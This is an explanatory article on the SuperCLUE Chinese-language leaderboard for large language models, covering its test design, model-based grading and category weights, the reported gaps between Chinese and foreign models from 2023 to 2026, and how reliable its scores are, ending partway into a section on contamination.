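# SuperCLUE: the Chinese-language leaderboard comparing Chinese and foreign language models

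## What SuperCLUE is and how a round of testing is run

SuperCLUE is a series of Chinese-language tests for large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions or follow written instructions. A Chinese team called CLUE runs the tests and publishes tables that rank models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI alongside models from OpenAI and Google. Each published round, or edition, has its own questions, weights and list of models, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

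CLUE stands for Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation, originally the name of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models) that the team released in 2020 for the much smaller language models of the time. CLUE (2023) launched SuperCLUE on 9 May 2023 as its successor for general-purpose models. The team wanted to know how well Chinese models did on different tasks and how they compared with leading foreign models and with people.

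*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), an academic paper released in July, described a rather different test from the one launched in May, and it is the source of most of what outsiders know about the design. ChinAI, the newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, has followed the project since the start. Its *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* credits the project to university researchers, many of them from Westlake University in Hangzhou. The affiliations in the paper are less academic, with seven of its ten authors listing CLUE and three listing Westlake. By October 2024 the team was calling itself an "independent, 3rd-party" evaluator of artificial general intelligence, a phrase Ding quotes in ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones*.

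The team also keeps specialised leaderboards, and CLUE's GitHub page lists ones for safety, finance, agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step jobs), image understanding and video generation, among others. The rest of this section describes one round of the general test.

### Choosing the models

The first edition had ten models. The foreign models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The Chinese models included iFLYTEK's SparkDesk, MiniMax and ChatGLM-130B. CLUE picked models that it considered representative and could access. It also invited developers to apply, and received more than 20 applications within two days of the launch. The team admitted that the list was incomplete, partly because some Chinese companies had not yet opened their models to the public, and that the models differed a lot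 in size.

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models in July 2023, eight of them Chinese. Three of the Chinese models, from Baidu, 360 and iFLYTEK, are missing from the study's public vote because the team could not connect them to its voting site. By April 2024, the SuperCLUE list had 32 models.

The number of models has since fallen, or at least press reports cover fewer of them. *中文大模型谁最强？* (2026), a report by the technology news site Kuai Keji (快科技) on the July 2026 edition, covers twelve models, all Chinese. TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) reports 19 Chinese and foreign models for November.

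Each entry on the list is a particular version of a model, sometimes in a particular setting. The November table, for example, lists Qwen3.8-Max-0902 and marks Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash as running with its "thinking" mode on. Alibaba's next model, Qwen4-Max, scored 18.39 points higher than that September version of Qwen3.8-Max, so a SuperCLUE score for "Qwen" means little without the full model name.

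### Writing the questions

All the questions in May 2023 were multiple-choice, with four options and one right answer. They came in three groups. The first tested basic abilities in ten areas, such as dialogue, logic, code and role-play. The second tested professional abilities in more than 50 school, university and vocational subjects, from high-school physics to accounting. The third tested abilities specific to Chinese in ten areas, including idioms, classical poetry, couplets, dialects and the shapes of characters.

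One of the basic questions, in Ding's translation, describes two men talking. One praises the other for the way he handles things, and the other replies 哪里哪里, which is literally "where, where?" The model has to choose what the reply means:

- the man is slurring his speech
- he wants to hear which strengths the speaker has in mind
- he is being modest
- he is challenging the speaker

The answer is modesty. The second option is there to catch a model that reads the words literally.

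CLUE acknowledged at the time that the basic and Chinese-specific sets were small and that multiple choice might be a poor way to test subjective or open questions. The July paper addressed the second concern with a three-part test.

The first was a set of anonymous battles between models on a site called the LangYa Leaderboard, named after a television series about heroes fighting for the top spot. A user typed in a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. The team collected 9,900 votes from 15 May 2023 onwards, and treated the share of battles a model won or tied as the gold standard for how good it was in practice.

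For the second part, the team wrote 600 open-ended questions, which models answered in free text. The questions covered ten categories, drawn from what users of the site had been asking about, and each category had 30 single questions and 30 with a follow-up. GPT-4 graded each answer by comparing it with ChatGPT's answer to the same question.

The third part consisted of the 300 single questions rewritten as multiple choice. GPT-3.5 wrote four options for each question, and human reviewers corrected them in three passes, with three people on each. The question stems were the same in both formats, so a difference between a model's two results could not come from the topics.

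The eight Chinese models came out like this:

| Model | Multiple choice: % right | Open-ended, single question: % won or tied against ChatGPT | User votes: % won or tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | 60.67 | 65.32 | 86.69 |
| SparkDesk | 55.67 | 59.52 | – |
| Wenxin Yiyan | 56.67 | 57.09 | – |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.24 | 51.19 | 82.76 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.67 | 42.33 | 85.63 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.67 | 29.05 | 72.48 |
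| 360 Brain | 56.38 | 28.91 | – |
| MOSS | 41.00 | 27.00 | 69.01 |

Seven of the eight sit at roughly 55–60% on multiple choice. On the open-ended versions of the same questions, those seven run from 29% to 65%. 360 Brain is slightly ahead of SparkDesk in the first column and has less than half its score in the second. (The paper's text at one point gives the open-ended range as 12.50% to 41.48%, which does not match its own table.)

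With 300 questions, a score near 57% has a sampling error of about three points, so the multiple-choice test could barely distinguish these seven models. That is a good reason to switch to open answers, as the team did.

Xu and colleagues also claimed that the right mix of formats predicts what users prefer. Multiple-choice accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.795 with the user votes, which was not statistically significant. The follow-up questions alone reached 0.899, and a blend of 49% multiple choice and 51% follow-up questions reached 0.940.

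This looks much shakier because the correlations rest on only five models. The five Chinese models with user votes in the table above reproduce the 0.795 exactly. The same paper has user votes for two more models, Claude-instant and RWKV-World-7B, and including them lowers the correlation to about 0.40 for multiple choice and 0.69 for the follow-up questions. RWKV accounts for most of the drop, because users gave it a win-or-tie rate of 80% while it came last on everything else. Across all seven models, the follow-up questions still correlate better with user votes than multiple choice does, but the evidence is too weak to support the 49/51 recipe.

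After 2023 the questions got harder and focused less on the Chinese language itself. The April 2024 edition had 2,194 questions, on coding, logical reasoning, language understanding, role-play and safety among other things. By October there was a separate "Hard" set for high-level reasoning and precise instruction following. In one of its questions, translated by ChinAI, a company wants as many people as possible at a conference, on a budget of 1,000,000 yuan. Food costs *c* per person, the venue has an area of *A* square metres, and the rent per square metre is *k* times the number of attendees *p*. The model has to find the best *p* using Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for optimising under a constraint. The total cost is *p*(*kA* + *c*), so the answer is 1,000,000/(*kA* + *c*), or the venue's capacity if that is smaller. The model answers in free text, but unlike a short story,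 its response can be checked against a correct answer.

The July 2026 edition had six categories:

- agentic coding, meaning programming tasks that a model completes over many steps, using tools and running code (this replaced ordinary code generation)
- mathematics
- science
- precise instruction following
- hallucination control, which tests whether a model avoids making things up
- agent planning, which tests whether it can break a complex job into steps

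By November there were five categories. Mathematics and science had become a single reasoning task, planning was gone, and a new category, very long context, tested work on very long inputs. Neither list has a category for idioms, poetry or dialects. The prompts are in Chinese, but a 2026 score mostly measures reasoning, coding and reliability, and much less the knowledge of Chinese that a third of the original category headings referred to.

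### Collecting the answers

In May 2023, every model got the same prompt for a given question and had to pick A, B, C or D. Three people also independently answered each basic and Chinese-specific question, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The human score was 98% on the basic questions and 95% on the Chinese-specific ones. There was no human score for the professional subjects. The prompts in the July paper included no worked examples, on the grounds that real users seldom supply any.

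Test conditions matter much more in agentic coding, because a model can now run out of time. According to the November figures in 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max-0902 timed out on 69.23% of the coding tasks, and the preview version of Tencent's Hy4 on 26.92%. Their successors, Qwen4-Max and the finished Hy4, had no timeouts, and both gained 15.38 points on coding. Some of that gain may come from speed rather than skill, but the published figures don't separate the two. The team also tracks cost, which was about 1.90 yuan per question for Qwen4-Max, 87% less than for its predecessor, and 2.52 yuan for Hy4.

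The coding test almost certainly had 26 tasks, each worth 3.85 points within the category, since 69.23% is 18/26, 26.92% is 7/26, the new models' coding score of 57.69 is 15/26, and the gain of 15.38 is 4/26.

Qwen3.8-Max-0902 must have scored 42.31 on coding, or 11 of 26 tasks, although it finished only 8 in time. So a timeout can't have meant an automatic zero. Perhaps the graders tested whatever code the model had written when time ran out.

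### Grading

Scoring multiple-choice answers takes little judgement. When a model replied with a sentence instead of a letter, a program tried to extract its choice. If the program found none, CLUE marked the answer wrong, reasoning that the model had failed to follow the instructions. Several people also checked all the answers in that first round and got basically the same results as the program.

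The team had thousands of free-text answers to grade, so it used model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In the July 2023 paper, GPT-4 compared the tested model's answer to each question with ChatGPT's and picked the better one or declared a tie. For follow-up questions, it read the whole exchange but focused on the second reply. Xu and colleagues took steps to counter some known biases of model judges, such as favoring longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

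A model's score was the share of its comparisons with ChatGPT that it won or tied. Because ties counted in full, a model exactly as good as ChatGPT would score well over 50%. The scheme also left little room from the start for higher scores, since GPT-4 already got 94.64% across the 600 questions.

By April 2024 the team had changed the judges and the scale. Four models, including GPT-4 Turbo, graded answers from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the grades. A 1–5 scale doesn't rely on comparison with a fixed opponent, which can become outdated. The 2026 agentic coding scores move in steps of one twenty-sixth, so each task appears to be marked pass or fail.

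### Weighting the categories

The total score is a weighted average, out of 100, of a model's scores in the edition's categories. If $s_i$ is the score in category *i* and $w_i$ is that category's weight, then

$$T = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

快科技 gives the weights for July 2026:

| Category | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic coding | 25% |
| Mathematics | 18% |
| Science | 16% |
| Precise instruction following | 16% |
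| Hallucination control | 16% |
| Agent planning | 9% |

The top two results in that edition show how much the category weights affect the total score. Qwen3.8-Max came first with 71.48 and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 second with 70.68. Kimi led in agentic coding, 75.79 to 68.42. That 7.37-point lead was worth 1.84 points in the total, while the same lead in planning would have been worth only 0.66. Qwen more than made up the 1.84 points in the other five categories, with especially clear leads in hallucination control and planning.

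The order is sensitive to the weights. If agentic coding counted for 33% instead of 25%, with the other weights reduced in proportion, Kimi would have come first. The 25% weight is a legitimate judgment call, but the coding column is more useful to someone who mainly wants a coding model.

TechWeb gives category scores for some of the November models but no weights. July's can't simply carry over, because the categories changed.

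### Publishing the ranking

At launch, CLUE planned to update the ranking every month and release the questions after each round. By April 2024, an edition came with a 72-slide report. The team can also add models between editions. On 18 November 2026, two weeks after the November ranking came out, it published scores for Qwen4-Max and Hy4. 快科技 calls this a new round, but Kimi-K3.1-Pro has the same score as before, 61.46, so the team seems to have run the two new models on the existing test.

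In the November ranking, models whose total scores differ by no more than one point count as tied. Qwen4-Max (61.61), Kimi-K3.1-Pro (61.46) and Hy4 (61.01) therefore share first place among Chinese models. July's first- and second-place models, 0.80 points apart, would have tied under the same rule.

A band like this needs a starting score, or a chain of small differences could tie the whole table together. Hy4's preview version scored 42.96 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 42.06, less than a point apart, yet TechWeb puts Hy4 in the group at fourth to fifth place and Doubao in sixth. That would make sense if the team measures the point downwards from the best model in each group. Under that rule, two models on neighbouring ranks can have closer scores than two that share a rank.

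One point is also a narrow band for a test of this size. If agentic coding still counted for 25% of the total score in November, each of its 26 tasks was worth 0.96 points.

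## What the reports say about the gap between Chinese and foreign models

### Calculating the gap

When a SuperCLUE report gives a gap between Chinese and foreign models, it compares only two of them: the foreign model with the highest total score in that edition and the Chinese model with the highest. If *F* and *C* are those two totals, then

$$\text{point gap} = F - C, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{F - C}{F} \times 100\%$$

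The reports and the press give the gap in both percentage points and percentages, which are easy to mix up. In May 2023, CLUE put the best Chinese model, iFLYTEK's SparkDesk, 23 percentage points behind GPT-4. The team's October 2024 report, which ChinAI summarises, gives the gap for May 2023 as 30.12%.

The 23-point and 30.12% gaps between GPT-4 and SparkDesk agree if the percentage is relative to GPT-4's total. Dividing 23 by 0.3012 gives about 76, which should be GPT-4's total, and leaves SparkDesk with about 53. (The 23 is rounded, so GPT-4's total could be anything from 74.7 to 78.0.) The text of the May report gives differences between models rather than totals. If the team had divided by SparkDesk's score instead, SparkDesk would have had about 76 and GPT-4 about 99, ahead of the people who answered the questions. That is implausible because CLUE wrote that people still had the advantage,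 by 30 points in calculation.

The 30% lead was 23 points. The same lead in points is a larger percentage of a lower total. For example, five points is 6.3% of 80 and 8.3% of 60.

Blank cells in the table are figures missing from the public summaries. Totals from different editions are not comparable.

| Edition | Best foreign model | Best Chinese model | Point gap | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
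| May 2023 | GPT-4 | SparkDesk | 23 | 30.12% |
| July 2023, multiple choice | GPT-4, 70.67 | MiniMax, 60.67 | 10.00 | 14.2% |
| July 2023, open-ended | GPT-4, 94.64 | MiniMax, 57.94 | 36.70 | 38.8% |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 79.13 | | over 4 | over 5% |
| August 2024 | | | about 1 | 1.29% |
| October 2024 | o1-preview | | about 6 | 8.19% |
| March 2026 | | Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, 71.53 | at least 0.95 | at least 1.3% |
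| July 2026 | | Qwen3.8-Max, 71.48 | | |
| November 2026 | Gemini | Qwen4-Max, 61.61 | | |

### From 30% to 1%, and back to 8%

In May 2023, CLUE wrote that Chinese models were gradually closing the gap with foreign models. It had results from only one edition of SuperCLUE at that point, so the claim can't have come from SuperCLUE data. The gap did narrow over the next fifteen months.

The size of the gap in 2023 depended a lot on which foreign model was used for comparison. Most of the gap SuperCLUE measured between Chinese and foreign models was GPT-4's lead over all other models, including foreign ones. SparkDesk was 23 points behind GPT-4 but 13 behind GPT-3.5. On the July paper's open-ended questions, MiniMax was 36.70 points behind GPT-4 but 11.57 behind Claude-instant, a light version of Anthropic's model.

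The gap also depended on the question format. Xu and colleagues give no single total, but GPT-4 led MiniMax by 14% on multiple choice, 31% on single open-ended questions and 50% on the follow-up questions. The open-ended figures are based on win-or-tie rates against ChatGPT, not exam scores. None of the three gaps should be compared directly with May's 30.12%.

The July paper adds a breakdown by subject. On the open-ended questions, MiniMax trailed GPT-4 by about 15 points in role-play, 61 in code generation, 65 in logic and 68 in calculation. Part of the gap in the last three subjects came from MiniMax being particularly weak at them. In calculation, Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan was the best Chinese model, scoring 60% to MiniMax's 32%, which put it 40 points behind GPT-4. Each category had at most 60 questions, which is enough to distinguish a 15-point gap from a 68-point one but too few for much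 finer comparisons.

ChinAI reports that by April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was more than four points ahead of both Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3, from the start-up Baichuan. A Taiwanese news item about the same set of 2,194 questions, *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*, gives GPT-4 Turbo's total as 79.13, so the gap was more than 5% of that score.

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, announced that SuperCLUE had given its SenseChat V5 a total score of 80.03, which was 0.90 points more than GPT-4 Turbo. By this total, the gap between Chinese and foreign models had closed in spring 2024, though SenseChat was still far behind GPT-4 in coding. The comparison also used the January version of GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI had already released a newer one in April. The web version of GPT-4 scored 75.32 on the same questions, so the choice of OpenAI model changed the comparison by almost four points,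 about as much as the whole gap in the April report.

SuperCLUE's own series shows foreign models still ahead by 1.29% in August 2024. If the leader's total was between 70 and 85, that is about one point, which would have been close to a draw under the one-point tie rule of November 2026.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the gap went back up to about 8%.

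The gap can widen even if Chinese models do no worse, because it compares only the best model on each side and a single new release can change it. Suppose the best foreign model scores 70 points and the best Chinese model 69.1, a gap of 1.29%. If a new foreign model then scores 75.3 on the same test, the gap grows to 8.2%, though the Chinese scores haven't changed. A strong new Chinese model can close the gap just as suddenly. The published gap therefore depends partly on whether an edition came out just before or just after a major release.

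*AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* (Cheung, 2024), an English-language article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, misdates this jump. Cheung writes that o1-preview widened the gap to 8.19% in August 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until 12 September. The 8.19% figure comes from the October report. The gap in August was 1.29%, the figure ChinAI gives.

### What the October 2024 gap consisted of

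The October report split its results in several ways, and the gap looks completely different depending on the part:

| Part | Best foreign model | Best Chinese model | Point gap | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard tasks | o1-preview, 64.89 | GLM-4-Plus, 51.09 | 13.80 | 21.3% |
| Humanities | ChatGPT-4o-latest, 77.10 | 76.96 | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| Models under 10 billion parameters | Gemma-2-9b-it, 55.48 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 60.61 | −5.13 | −9.2% |

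(A negative gap is a Chinese lead.)

One question in the Hard set required models to help students choose courses within a budget by working out the number of courses, their length and the number of students. According to the Jamestown Foundation article, o1-preview reasoned through the problem and got the right answer, while Chinese models often missed crucial steps. They also made mistakes in following formatting instructions. On humanities tasks, such as historical analysis and role-play, the best Chinese score was almost equal to OpenAI's.

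The overall gap of 8% averaged near-equality on one kind of task with a gap of more than 20% on another. It overstated the difference for tasks like writing marketing copy in Chinese and greatly understated it for frontier reasoning, where o1-preview had just raised the top score.

The science, humanities and Hard scores also allow a rough estimate of the overall gap in points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a total of 68.90, so the best Chinese model scored at least that. With a relative gap of 8.19%, o1-preview's total was then 75.0 or higher. If the total was a plain average of those three scores, and 77.10 was the best humanities score, o1-preview's total was at most about 76.0, given its 86.07 in science. At either end of that range, the gap is a little over 6 points.

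#### Open-weight and small models

Chinese models took the lead among open-weight models during 2024. In April, Meta's Llama 3 was still ahead, although ChinAI notes that Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models did well at several sizes and that some Chinese start-ups' models had passed Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. By October, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 were ahead of the best Llama models. ChinAI reports that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored only 2.34 points below the average of the world's top five closed models. That is an impressive result for a model that anyone can download, but it was still at least six points behind o1-preview, the best of the five.

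The Chinese lead was clearest among small models, which can run on a phone or in a car. These have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.61 and Zhipu's GLM-4-9B-Chat scored 56.83, both ahead of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. Four of the six small models that scored above 50 were Chinese. On average, the Chinese models scored 7.14 points higher than the foreign ones.

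The October figures don't show how much of this comes from better engineering and how much from more Chinese text in the training data, but a comparison in the first edition suggests that the Chinese text matters. Vicuna-13B and BELLE-13B were the same size and both built on Meta's LLaMA, but BELLE had additional training on Chinese and scored more than 10 points higher. I expect this effect to matter more for a 7-billion-parameter model than for GPT-4, because a small model has less capacity to learn a language that its developers did not prioritise.

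### 2025 and 2026

Rankings for 2025 are easier to find than total scores. 天天值得买's *2026国产AI多极引領，海外仅剩三短板* (2026), a blog article reposted on the Chinese portal Sina, says that DeepSeek-R1 led the Chinese models in January 2025. It also says that in the 2025 annual report, Qwen tied with Google for first place in the world in mathematics, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5-Thinking ranked first alone in code generation. Chinese models remained weak at hallucination control and precise instruction following.

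If those placings are right, Chinese models were level with or ahead of foreign models in mathematics and code generation by the end of 2025. In 2023, MiniMax had trailed GPT-4 by more than 60 points in both calculation and code. Instruction following was still a problem, as it had been on the Hard set.

#### March 2026: a distance from third place

The same article has figures for March 2026, when SuperCLUE tested 22 models. The American models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took the top three places. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, scored 71.53, which was 0.95 points behind third-placed GPT-5.4. The article concludes that Chinese and foreign models now differ by only fractions of a point.

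This doesn't follow, because the gap is measured from first place and the article doesn't give the winner's score. GPT-5.4 must have scored 72.48, so the gap is at least 0.95 points, or 1.3%. It would be 2.0% if the winner scored 73 and 7.1% if the winner scored 77. The article is also a weak source, a repost with no link to the underlying table, so even the 71.53 is best treated as provisional.

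On SuperCLUE's separate leaderboard for image understanding, the size and direction of the gap depend on which foreign model is compared. In February 2026, ByteDance's Doubao scored 81.20, about eight points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (73.31) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (72.99), according to 天天值得买. But Seekool's *Gemini 3.1-Pro-Preview Tops SuperCLUE-VLM Rankings* (2026) gives Google's model 84.87, so Doubao, the best Chinese model of those reported, was 3.67 points (4.3%) behind.

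Chinese models did better in the open-weight ranking. According to 天天值得买, the top three models there in March were all Chinese, including Kimi-K2.5-Thinking and a large Qwen3.5 model.

#### July and November 2026

The July ranking, as 快科技 reported it, included twelve models, all Chinese, so it doesn't show how they compare with foreign models. Qwen3.8-Max came first among them with 71.48, followed by Kimi-K3 with 70.68. Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro was almost five points behind Kimi-K3 with 65.95, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 65.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 64.4. Qwen's score was close to the 71.53 Doubao got in March, but this doesn't show that China's best models had stood still, because July's test had a new and heavily weighted coding category.

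The November coverage included foreign models again, and one of them still led. TechWeb's report on the 19-model ranking lists Gemini first overall and Kimi-K3.1-Pro first among Chinese models, with a score of 61.46.

Qwen4-Max and Hy4 joined the ranking two weeks later, each scoring more than 18 points higher than its previous version. But the best Chinese total rose by only 0.15 points, from Kimi's 61.46 to Qwen's 61.61, so the gap to Gemini's score could shrink by at most that much. The new models' main effect was to increase the number of Chinese companies at the top from one to three.

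Chinese models improved more in the areas where they had been weak. Qwen4-Max scored 73.61 in hallucination control, up 40.56 points on its predecessor, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Hy4 gained 18.97 points in precise instruction following but reached only 50.00, which was still the best score among Chinese models. Whether Chinese models caught up with foreign ones depends on how Gemini and the others scored in the same categories.

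OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same week that Qwen4-Max and Hy4 got their scores. This was too late for the original November ranking, so comparisons based on that ranking omit one of the strongest foreign models now available.

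## How to check whether a score or ranking is reliable

Many of the SuperCLUE results that people quote depend on differences of a point or two. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was about one point in August 2024, and 0.80 points separated first place from second in July 2026. Differences that small can come from the graders, the choice of questions or the weighting of the scores as easily as from the models.

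### The judges

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 by having people judge a subset of the same answers. The win rates from GPT-4 and from the human raters had a correlation of 0.80, which the paper calls "a high agreement of 80%". The correlation shows that models with higher win rates from GPT-4 also tended to have higher ones from people, not how often the two agreed. It would have been the same if GPT-4 had added 20 points to every model's win rate.

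According to ChinAI, the team did a more direct check in April 2024. It picked 100 questions at random, reviewed the grades from its four model judges by hand and found an average reliability of 93.80%. ChinAI doesn't explain what counted as a match on the 1–5 scale, or whether the reviewers saw the model's grade before choosing their own. Seeing it first would make a match more likely.

If the 93.80% is right, and the other 6.2% of grades were all one step too high and all favoured the same model, that model's total would rise by only 1.2 to 1.6 points, depending on how the team converts grades to a 100-point scale. This is too little to explain GPT-4 Turbo's four-point lead over Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3 in that edition, but it's more than SenseChat's 0.90-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo.

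It is harder to check whether a judge model favours models from its own family. GPT-4 was the only judge in July 2023 and also ranked first. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first in April 2024, when it was one of four judges.

The 2023 paper gives some reason to doubt GPT-4's judgments on logic and calculation. In multiple-choice form, GPT-4 got only 12 of the 30 logic questions and 16 of the 30 calculation questions right. But when it compared its own answers to the open-ended versions of these questions with ChatGPT's, it rated every one a win or a tie. MiniMax, the best Chinese model, was also furthest behind in logic and calculation on open-ended questions, by 65 and 68 points. On multiple choice, which needs no judge, it was 13 points behind in logic and 30 in calculation.

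GPT-4's lead could have explanations other than bias. A model gets credit for matching ChatGPT, even when both answers are wrong, and models may do better when they can write out their reasoning than when they have to pick a letter. Xu and colleagues also say they took steps to make up for GPT-4's weakness at grading mathematics and reasoning, and in an example they publish, the judge's comments mention a reference answer. But users never voted on GPT-4's answers, so their votes can't show how much of its lead was real. Any such bias would have made Chinese models look further behind than they were.

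Using four judges instead of one reduces the effect of a judge's bias toward related models, because each judge's score makes up only a quarter of the average. Pass-or-fail coding tasks should reduce it further. 快科技 doesn't name the judges in its reports on the 2026 editions, so readers can't tell which models were graded by a related model.

#### Agreement with users

The team has twice compared its scores with the votes of ordinary users. The first comparison produced the 49/51 formula of 2023, which had a 0.94 correlation with user votes. That correlation was calculated from only five models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.34 to 1.00.

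Even that is too favorable, because the team chose the blend that best fit those same five models and didn't then test it on others. Adding the other two models with user votes lowers the correlation to 0.61.

The second comparison was with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. ChinAI reports that the correlations in April 2024 were "very high" but gives no coefficient.

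Whatever the figure was, it probably doesn't apply to 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists scores from the same site, now called Arena, for 16–22 November, with Qwen 3.8 Max at 1484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1482. On this scale, a two-point lead means Qwen would win about 50.3% of votes between them. In SuperCLUE's November edition, by contrast, Kimi-K3.1-Pro was 18 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max-0902.

Arena may have tested a version of Qwen other than 0902, but the most likely explanation for the different results is that the two sites now measure different things. Arena's overall ranking reflects which answers users prefer, while SuperCLUE's total includes long coding tasks on which this Qwen model repeatedly ran out of time. A high SuperCLUE score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that people will prefer a model in conversation.

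### The number of questions

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which questions the team chose. The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary if the team drew other sets of questions of the same kind and size.

Sampling error was a minor problem in the April 2024 test, which had 2,194 questions. A total near 79 has a standard error of at most about 0.9 points, assuming the questions count equally and are independent. GPT-4 Turbo's four-point lead is much larger than that.

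The published percentages for agentic coding in November 2026 imply that the test had only 26 tasks. A 52-task test would also fit, but only if every model happened to pass an even number of tasks. With 26 tasks, the 57.69 that Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored has a standard error of 9.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 39 to 75.

An error in the coding score affects the total in proportion to coding's weight, which 快科技 gives for July but not for November. At July's 25%, an error of 9.7 points in coding changes the total by 2.4 points, more than twice the one-point tie band. If November's five categories counted equally, the change would be 1.9 points. At any weight above 26%, a single coding task would change the total by more than the tie band.

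The other categories aren't necessarily much larger. Hy4 scored 50.00 in precise instruction following, 18.97 points higher than its preview version. The smallest test that could produce both scores has 58 items, with Hy4 getting 29 right and the preview 18. On a test of that size, the standard error of Hy4's score would be 6.6 points.

One argument for the tie band is that models in the same edition answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores. This makes the difference between two models' scores more reliable than either score alone. How much more reliable depends on whether the models fail the same tasks, and checking that requires task-by-task results. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 each passed 15 of 26 tasks, but they could have passed the same 15 or had as few as four in common.

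July's coding scores fit a test with 95 equal marks, of which Kimi-K3 earned 72 and Qwen3.8-Max earned 65. They don't fit a test with 26 tasks, so the test seems to have changed between the two editions. If each mark was a separate task, Kimi's lead of 7.37 points came from seven tasks. That lead is unlikely to be luck if Kimi passed every task Qwen did plus seven more, but it could easily be luck if Kimi passed 16 tasks that Qwen failed and Qwen passed nine that Kimi failed.

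Tests of tasks that take a model many steps are often small because such tasks are expensive to write and run. *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026), an article about leaderboards in general by the technology writer Alter, describes a 60-task coding test by the US data-labelling company Surge AI. Each task is worth about 1.7 points, so models two or three points apart differ by one or two tasks.

### The weights

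In July, a higher weight for agentic coding would have put Kimi-K3 ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. The team published all six weights, so readers can calculate how much higher it would have needed to be.

The coding score and the total are enough to work out each model's average on the other five categories. It is 72.50 for Qwen and 68.98 for Kimi. If *w* is the coding weight and the other weights keep their proportions, the totals are

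$$T_{\text{Qwen}} = 68.42\,w + 72.50\,(1-w), \qquad T_{\text{Kimi}} = 75.79\,w + 68.98\,(1-w)$$

| Coding weight | Qwen3.8-Max | Kimi-K3 | Qwen's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 71.68 | 70.34 | 1.34 |
| 25% (actual) | 71.48 | 70.68 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 71.15 | 71.23 | −0.07 |
| 45% | 70.66 | 72.04 | −1.38 |

The two lines cross at a coding weight of 32.3%. Under the one-point tie rule that the team applied in November, the models would tie at any coding weight between about 23% and 42%. Almost any weight in that range would be a reasonable choice, so it is much safer to read the July table as a tie between Qwen and Kimi than as a win for Qwen.

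SuperCLUE publishes its weights, which makes this check possible and counts in its favour. Readers can also substitute weights that suit their own purpose. But even within a single category, the order of the models depends on the test. On Surge AI's 60 tasks, Qwen 3.8 Max scored 20.6% and Kimi K3 scored 13.3%, whereas SuperCLUE ranked Kimi higher in July. Alter points out that Qwen ran inside Alibaba's own coding tool and Kimi inside a third-party one, which may have lowered Kimi's score.

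### Comparing editions

Qwen3.8-Max scored 71.48 in July, and Qwen3.8-Max-0902 scored 43.22 in November. These two scores don't by themselves show that Alibaba's model got worse.

Coding timeouts are an obvious possible cause of the 28-point drop, but they can't explain most of it. The 0902 version ran out of time on 69.23% of the coding tasks. 快科技's July report had already put Qwen and Kimi among the slow models, so a tighter time limit or longer tasks would have hurt them. But Qwen failed 15 of the 26 coding tasks, and passing those 15 would have raised its total by only 14.4 points at a 25% weight.

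Other models' scores are a better clue. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, listed under the same name in both editions, fell 23.89 points, from 65.95 to 42.06. It's unlikely that two companies' models got that much worse in the same few months. The November test was probably much harder, which would explain most of Qwen's drop too. One shared model is weak evidence, though, and it could have been updated or run with different settings under the same name.

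That still leaves Qwen's drop about four points larger than Doubao's. The timeouts, changes in the 0902 version, or the new mix of categories could explain the difference. In July, Qwen had a clear lead in hallucination control. The November figures imply that the 0902 version scored 33.05 in that category, but the totals don't show whether the model or the questions changed.

Comparisons within the November edition are more reliable. Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points higher than the 0902 version, apparently on the same test. Faster coding can explain only part of that gain, because coding has a 25% weight and the whole coding gain added 3.8 points to the overall score. For comparisons over time, it makes more sense to track the gaps between models that appear in both editions. Qwen's lead over Doubao, for instance, fell from 5.53 points in July to 1.16 in November.

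### Secrecy and contamination

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it raises the score without making the model better at anything else.

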